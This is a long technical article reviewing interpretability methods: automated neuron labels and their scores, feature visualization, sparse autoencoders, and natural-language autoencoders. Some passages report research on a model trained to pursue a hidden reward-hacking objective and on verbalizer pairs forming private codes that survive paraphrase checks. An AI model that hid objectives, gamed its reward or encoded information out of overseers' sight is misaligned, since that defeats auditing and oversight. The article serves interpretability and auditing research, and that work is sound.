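Vague wording also makes a label harder to prove wrong, since a generous reader can stretch it to cover whatever the neuron does. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a more exact form, such as a programming language, though that would lose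 much of what makes labels attractive.

### Cheaper scores

Paulo and colleagues developed their scoring methods for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. A dictionary can contain millions of features, and simulating each one's activation on every token is expensive. In detection, a language model receives a label and several excerpts, and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. Both methods are at least five times cheaper than simulation, and both include text that doesn't activate the feature.

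Another of their methods, intervention scoring, tests a label against what the feature does. The researchers let the model write text with and without the feature strengthened, and measure how much more probability a second model assigns to the label after seeing the altered text. This identified features that would have scored poorly on the other methods. One made the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activated it had no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on intervention scoring, so a poor label score may mean only that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe what the feature does.

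Detection and fuzzing are still poor at catching labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 measures of label quality. One check removed half the inputs that a correct label covered, and the other added as many wrong inputs as there were right ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five passed: F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and two others designed for rare events. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mix of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues had done, because the score often did not drop when they added wrong inputs.

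Balanced accuracy, a common measure for detection and fuzzing, failed in the same way. It averages the share of firing tokens and the share of silent tokens that the label gets right. For the "legal words" label, that is the average of 30% and 99.99%, or about 65%. Removing the 90 silent legal tokens from the text would leave the score at about 65%, because 90 errors are negligible among almost a million silent tokens.

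### How much the scores depend on the set-up

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows how consistent the scores were for the smaller model, Pythia-160M. Each number is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means the change made no difference, and a value near or below zero means a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next.

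| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature's score can reasonably differ between kinds of text, since a feature that responds to computer code rarely activates on Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between two general collections of web text. A new random draw from the same collection should hardly affect scores, yet for simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another. Average scores were much steadier, so reporting only averages hides the problem. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder, but differences between types accounted for much less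 of the variation than the choices in the table.

Fuzzing scores changed even when a label was reworded without changing its meaning. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of how well labels fitted the text (rank correlation 0.69, versus 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). The two studies used different models and features, but together they suggest that agreement with human judges is a poor reason to prefer a score.

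Chen asked whether a scorer needs the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Most of its excerpts for one GPT-2 model are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the middle token is nearly always marked in excerpts that activate the feature and rarely marked in the others. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. With marks placed at random in the inactive excerpts, the rule's score fell to 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the language models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 0.969.

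The scores from Bills and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their data list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first, and a rule that predicts firing throughout those five scored 0.227, above GPT-4's average of 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have exploited it. Chen also found no proof that such cues cause features to be ranked wrongly, although the test covered only 49 features. But a high score means less than it appears to. A rule can beat a fuzzing score of 0.84 without reading the label, and features from networks with random weights can also score well. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label beside every label's score.

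### Synthetic pictures

For image networks, researchers can also make a picture of what a neuron responds to. Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024) that researchers have kept refining the method in ways that make the pictures more intuitively appealing.

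Geirhos and colleagues showed that these pictures can be unrelated to what a neuron normally does. They added a small circuit to an image classifier to detect whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic picture. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. They could also make visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*, and the classifier's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

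Few developers would tamper with a network like this, so the study also examined an ordinary one. If a visualization of the "cat" neuron explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate the earlier layers in roughly the way cat photographs do. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were about as different from those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other things were, and they became more similar only in the last third.

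Like a list of top examples, a picture of the input that most strongly activates a neuron reveals little about how the neuron responds to other inputs. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a neuron that detects random static. The input that activates it most may be a plain grey square, because grey is the most likely value for each pixel, but real static never looks like that. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network and other methods to confirm the findings.

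### A label as an index entry

The same advice is a good defence of labels. In the million-token text, the neuron fires on one token in 5,000 overall but on 40% of legal tokens, so a legal token is 2,000 times as likely to fire it as a random token. This makes the neuron a good place to start looking for where the model processes legal language, even though its label has a recall of only 30%. But a text may contain legal language even if the neuron doesn't fire, because 60% of legal tokens don't fire it.

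Automatic labels do contain this kind of information. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested a labelling method on artificial modules whose function was known, and the method often identified that function correctly. Chen rebuilt the simulation test with excerpts cut at random places, so that position provided no clues. Jev, a commercial model, then achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels swapped between features. The correlation with the real labels is modest, but it must have come almost entirely from the labels.

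A researcher who treats a label as a hypothesis looks for cases where it fails. For the legal neuron, they could read some of the texts that activate it more weakly, try legal words that are missing from the top 20, and repeat the search on another collection of texts. OpenAI found that labels scored better when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised the label based on the neuron's responses to them. If the label is meant to explain the model's behaviour, the researcher also has to change the neuron's activation and check whether the model's handling of legal text changes.

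## Features found by sparse autoencoders

Some neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the neurons' activations with a much larger set of features, each meant to represent one concept. These features are easier to label than neurons, but that doesn't show that the network uses them.

### Why a neuron responds to unrelated things

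According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer that computes 2,304 numbers has only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model probably needs more concepts than that. The layer can represent more concepts if their directions aren't all at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, for legal, baseball and cooking text, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A passage about baseball then gives the first neuron a value of −0.5 and the second a value of 0.87. The first neuron's value changes with all three topics and the second's with two, so no one-topic label fits either neuron, although each topic has its own direction.

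Overlap causes interference. Reading a feature means multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. For the baseball passage, this gives about 1 for baseball and −0.5 for each of the other topics, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A passage about both baseball and cooking produces (−1, 0), and the reading for each of those topics is 0.5, half the true value. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

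In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe toy networks that learned to represent more features than they had dimensions. They also warn that a neuron can respond to unrelated features without superposition. For example, if two features have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

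### What the training rewards

An SAE tries to recover the features' directions without knowing what they stand for. Its encoder multiplies an activation x by learned weights and applies a ReLU or a similar rule, which produces m numbers, z₁ to zₘ, most of them zero. Its decoder holds m directions, d₁ to dₘ, and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ. In the basic design, training minimises

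‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the active features' strengths. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the directions long and the z's tiny.

In the two-neuron example, a dictionary of the three topic directions can rebuild the baseball activation with a single entry of 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary of the two neuron axes needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so the penalty favours the topic directions.

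Many newer designs replace the penalty with a limit. TopK keeps only the k largest entries for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold and sets features below it to zero. Real dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features to rebuild activations of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 active at a time.

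Neither term of the objective measures whether a feature makes sense to a person or whether the network uses it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature by storing each activation as a separate entry, which would explain nothing.

### Features with gaps

The sparsity penalty also creates a fault called feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another, as "snake" implies "starts with S". Suppose that when the network processes "snake", it represents both concepts, each with strength 1, along directions at right angles. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept would incur a penalty of 2λ. It could instead learn a "snake" feature that points halfway between the two directions. This feature can reconstruct the activation by itself with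 a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "snake".

Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature may fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features have absorbed those cases. The label "starts with S" is easy to read and fits all the strongest examples, so the usual checks would miss the gap. The network's own representation has no such gap. An auditor who watched one feature to find a dangerous topic could miss the cases that another feature had absorbed.

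Larger dictionaries make absorption worse in most designs. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the average label score rose, but so did absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries of different sizes together, had much less of this problem but reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs of equal sparsity. A developer who compared designs only by reconstruction would therefore have rejected them.

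### Where legibility came in

The training objective does not include readability, so readability could influence the research only through the features researchers chose to show and the scores they used to compare dictionaries.

Early papers persuaded people with striking examples. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) presented features for subjects such as DNA sequences and legal language in a very small language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The best-known one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This intervention is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects the output as its label suggests, but we can't judge much about the millions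 of other features from a few memorable ones.

Label scores, which measure how well a written label lets a language model predict when a feature fires, then became a standard part of SAE evaluation. In SAEBench, SAE features scored much higher than older units, including neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and single entries of the activation. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the scores often didn't distinguish between SAE designs, and that most papers proposing new designs evaluated them mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Legibility therefore probably did more to establish SAEs as a method than to help researchers choose between designs.

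Label scores can also improve when other measures do not. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), ten times as much training data raised the label score of one design from 0.69 to 0.74, while the accuracy of its best single feature at recognising a given concept stayed at 0.71. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the score depends on the quality of both the written label and the feature, so a good feature with a clumsy label gets a low score.

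### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested SAEs with the kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had applied to heatmaps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input) and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training.

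For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 features, and the researchers tested them by fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit the label. The scores for the trained and random networks were similar in many settings and overlapped in the largest model. A further control, which replaced each token's embedding with new noise each time the token occurred, scored close to chance.

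This control suggests why random networks produce legible features. A random network always receives the token "papers" as the same list of numbers, so the token leaves a recognisable trace in the activations even though the network has learned nothing about papers. An SAE can find that trace, and the label "papers" then describes the feature correctly. A label with a high score can therefore be faithful, but the score doesn't show that the feature comes from anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may already contain superposed features, which random layers preserve or even sharpen, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

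Some labels for features in random networks overstated what the features responded to. One feature responded to the token "Christian" in all three printed examples, two of which were about the fairy tales of Hans Christian Andersen. It was labeled as responding to proper nouns and to words often related to religion or technology. A reader who saw only the label might have thought the network had a concept of religion.

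Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones with a simple measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these broad features still had high label scores. Features in the random networks mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. The trained models therefore had more abstract features, but the average label score did not show this.

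The result also depends on the size and type of network. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control on one-layer models, and their label scores did distinguish the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues likewise found a clearer gap in small models than in large ones. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Text may be an especially easy test to pass because single words already carry meaning.

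### A trained network against a random one in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with more measures. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on one layer of Pythia-1B, using both the trained model and the untrained model, whose weights are random. SAEs on the trained model did slightly better on label scores and clearly better on most of the other measures. One of these was sparse probing, which tests how accurately a few features can identify a known property of a text, such as its language or the profession it describes. On this test, SAEs on the untrained model did only as well as single entries of the activation, or worse.

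Part of the gap comes from the network itself. A classifier given the whole activation identified these properties with 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one, so there was more for the trained model's SAE to find. The 84% accuracy in the random model also shows that much of the information in a text survives random layers.

Another large gap was in spurious correlation removal. This measure starts with a classifier that has learned to predict a person's profession partly from gender, and tests whether removing a few gender-related features corrects it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later found the measure unreliable. For two of four SAEs, the score got worse as training continued, even at standard settings. When many features were removed, the score was negatively correlated with SAE quality on artificial data where the right answer was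 known. The sparse probing result is therefore better evidence that SAEs find more in a trained network than in a random one.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each of four SAE designs a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, numbers that real users would have to guess. They counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, meaning that the two pointed in similar directions.

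In the easier version, every feature was equally common, appearing in 1 of every 160 activations. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which researchers would usually consider a fairly good reconstruction, but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

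In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features accounted for over half of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE could reconstruct much of the data while missing nearly all the rare features. Missing them would be a serious weakness in a safety audit, where the concept of interest may appear in very few texts.

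These features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on a more structured artificial dataset. TopK again recovered features best, while the others reconstructed the data well but recovered features poorly. But they caution that TopK's advantage did not carry over to activations from a real language model.

If many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, the one an SAE learns may depend on its random starting point. In an earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries shared about 30% of their features, so researchers can't treat a single dictionary as the network's list of concepts. A feature that appears under only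 one seed could still describe something in the network, though, because each dictionary may contain a different part of a larger set.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues could not check SAE features against the true features of real activations, so they built baseline SAEs that could only partly learn. Unlike Heap and colleagues, they left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at random values. Another let each direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The third froze the encoder's weights at random values, so random projections determined when each feature fired.

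The table gives their results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active at a time. Probing here means identifying a property of a text from one feature. Causal editing means changing one fact about a subject while leaving others unchanged, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

| | Fully trained | Directions nearly frozen | Directions frozen | Encoder frozen |
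|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE with nearly frozen directions averaged 0.88 on label scores, and the fully trained one averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

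The headline comparison makes the baselines look somewhat stronger than they were because it uses the best baseline for each measure. The 0.69 on probing came from frozen directions, and the 0.73 on editing came from nearly frozen directions. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across three layers of two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained.

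A small gap between scores can also matter when the baseline is already high. Karvonen and colleagues reached a probing accuracy of 0.65 on the same layer using a single entry of the activation and no SAE. The trained SAE improved on that baseline by 0.07 and the best frozen one by 0.04, so training nearly doubled a small improvement.

Causal editing also has a floor of about 0.5, which an edit that does nothing would score, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. On the Llama 3 8B layer, one baseline explained no variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The measure could hardly have separated good features from bad ones on that layer. The result for Gemma's middle layer is more informative because the scores there were well above 0.5.

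The nearly frozen directions could still turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within that range of any starting direction. But a direction can carry information about a feature without matching it. A direction that turned towards a feature could reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These declines are modest, so the extra freedom explains only part of the result.

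A label describes when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. In the two baselines that restricted decoder directions, the encoder still learned normally, so the labels could describe patterns that training had found. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Label scores therefore reflected damage to the encoder, but they were a poor guide to whether the decoder direction was right. This matters for anyone who uses that direction to change the model's behaviour.

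Later papers have compared SAEs with random dictionaries on their own tasks, with better results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match equivalent items across collections such as libraries of formal mathematics. Under a rule set in advance, the paper would keep its title only if the SAE clearly beat a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity on at least 12 of 16 tests. The SAE won 16 of 17 comparisons and tied the other. SAE features also outscored an equal number of random directions at clinical-trial prediction in *SAE-Audit* (2026). Neither random dictionary had any trained part, which makes them easier to beat than Korznikov's best baselines, but these results show that some tasks depend on what an SAE learns.

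### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEs can also perform worse than methods that don't use a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple methods achieved similar results. A Google DeepMind team reported in March 2025 that SAE features detected harmful requests less well than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

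*AxBench* (2025) tested steering, which means changing an activation to bring a chosen concept into the model's output. It reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, and that asking the model to include the concept worked best.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs, partly because it chose features by labels that a language model had written. They instead matched features to topics using posts that users of the Stack Exchange forums had tagged with terms such as "baseball". They kept the features that best separated posts with a tag from posts without it and that seemed likely to affect the output. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately, which AxBench had not done, and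 kept only the best matches. So better labels may not account for the whole improvement, and the typical feature probably steers less well.

These comparisons measure usefulness more than faithfulness. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an SAE learns without labels, so the probe has an advantage on any concept someone has already named. A feature could be real and still make a worse detector than a probe. However, if SAEs had found the network's own concepts cleanly, one would expect their features to have done better on these tasks.

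### Finding what nobody thought to look for

The strongest argument for SAEs is that they can help find concepts nobody has named. A probe for snow in wolf photographs is useful only to someone who already suspects that the model relies on snow, whereas an SAE provides a list of candidates to inspect. Gaps and missing features matter less here, because a researcher needs only one good lead and can test it in other ways.

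In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward model used to score its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the trained model. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. This is some evidence that SAEs help, but searching the training data by meaning also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

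Attribution graphs extend the method from single features to the steps of a computation. They often use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what part of a layer does to an activation instead of reconstructing the activation itself. The graph for a prompt shows which features contributed to later features and to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and its output changed to Sacramento.

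This test supports the explanation much more strongly than a label score could, because a merely plausible account of the steps would not have predicted the new answer. But it supports only the path that the researchers changed. They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, so a reader who saw only those would overestimate how often the method works.

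Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature by strength. The claim that the activations contain the feature is near the bottom of their scale, and a successful probe can support it. Claims about how the network computes its output are near the top and require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. On this scale, the Golden Gate Bridge and Texas features have better support than most entries in any dictionary, which have only a label and a score.

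Researchers are trying to improve both the dictionaries and the measures. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests designs intended to recover the same dictionary reliably, such as allowing features to take negative values. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature carries over to SAEs trained from other seeds, using SAEs with random decoders as controls.

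Developers build on whichever design scored best, so Chanin warns that if the measures are unreliable, effort will go into changes that only look like improvements. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, and on several common measures the best-scoring version differed for each seed. The most reliable measure of features' usefulness was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of the usual five, but even that separated similar designs poorly.

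## Plain-English descriptions of a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of features, who must then work out what each one means. An activation verbalizer is a language model that skips this step by describing another model's activation in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents verbalizers for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has used them to investigate new models before release.

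Readers can easily mistake the output for a transcript of the model's thoughts. Anthropic's general-audience announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper adds the caveat that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), which presents an independently developed and nearly identical method, reports that its outputs are often plausible but are usually guesses about the text surrounding the activation.

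### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study (the target model). The researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a list of numbers, and insert the activation where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description made up of four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads this description and outputs an estimate of the activation.

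For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the activation at the line break, before the model had written anything. The verbalizer described a playful children's verse, probably about a rabbit. The model then ended its second line with "rabbit".

Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

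L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is an activation scaled to length 1, V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and R turns the description back into an activation. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

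Both parts learn at the same time. Ordinary gradient training moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to the true activations. The gradient can't pass through the verbalizer's words, so the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

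### Where the readable English comes from

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. Suppose a verbalizer writes "recipe" for recipes and "court judgment" for court judgments, and the reconstructor converts both correctly. If the two labels are swapped in both the verbalizer and the reconstructor, every description becomes false but the loss stays the same. The same holds for any reversible rewriting s, even one that produces gibberish. A verbalizer that outputs s(V(h)), paired with a reconstructor that first undoes s, produces R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h)), which is the original reconstruction.

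Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, they give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text cut off at random points and have it list the four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from the word probabilities it learned in the first stage.

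They added the first stage because some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. This openly selects for legibility, which is reasonable because nobody can use a description they can't read. But Claude never saw the activations. It guessed from the text what a model might be thinking about, following a prompt that, in the paper's words, "deliberately leads the witness". An NLA's output resembles an account of a model's thoughts because its first training examples did, so the resemblance is not evidence that the account is right.

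The two parts could still hide information in the choice or order of words. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) likewise found that rewording by an uninvolved model did little damage. These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but they could miss codes that depend on meaning. If "recipe" stood for court judgments, a French translation might preserve the code along with the false statement.

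Codes of this kind can develop in practice. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which every fact was known. In all five runs of the standard method, reconstruction came to depend on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor could use the true statements but could make little use of the false ones, so the original pair had developed a private code. Dingeto did not find such a code in the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

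### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on questions with known answers, such as what a user's occupation is when the conversation reveals it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the score for the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the input. For one passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Such errors are usually related to the subject of the input. Claims were right more often when they concerned a text's theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend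 reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking anything important by another method.

Descriptions used this way have produced good leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, often before the prompt contained any plausible cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

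Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the errors in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the input. The input contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. For a text that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, a description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Yet the descriptions carried enough information for a language model that saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

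A claim that the text doesn't support can still be right about the target model, which may have inferred something unstated or expected the text to continue differently. But inference can't explain three invented names for a man whose name is in the text.

It is unclear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude models. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more accurate in either study.

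### Starting from false descriptions

If the descriptions get their style from Claude's summaries, they may also get much of their true content from them. Zhang and Turner tested this in July 2026, in a study that Lek and colleagues cite. They used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries. For the other, they told Claude to identify each text's relevant features and then write something related but false. For a text about a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

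After training, they ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge how many of the claims were true of the input text.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the input text, before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the input text, after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

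The false start barely reduced reconstruction quality, although about 99% of the resulting claims were false. Comparing the two NLAs by FVE would have shown almost no difference between them. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful, which fits the trend Lek and colleagues found.

Zhang and Turner propose two explanations. The first is that a few true fragments carry most of the information. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and both NLAs learned to do the same. For a text that broke off at "manual exer", both descriptions gave the final fragment as "exer" and mentioned exercise routines, but most of their other content was made up. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

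The other explanation is that the false claims are informative because they are false in a consistent way. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about Latin American crafts, a reconstructor can learn to treat the villages as a sign of such texts. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

Reinforcement learning did remove some of what Claude had added. In another run, Zhang and Turner appended "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The sentence disappeared from the verbalizer's output within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. When they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, the share of descriptions mentioning it fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, so text that is the same for every activation takes up space the verbalizer could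 use to reduce the error. False claims that vary with the input don't have this disadvantage.

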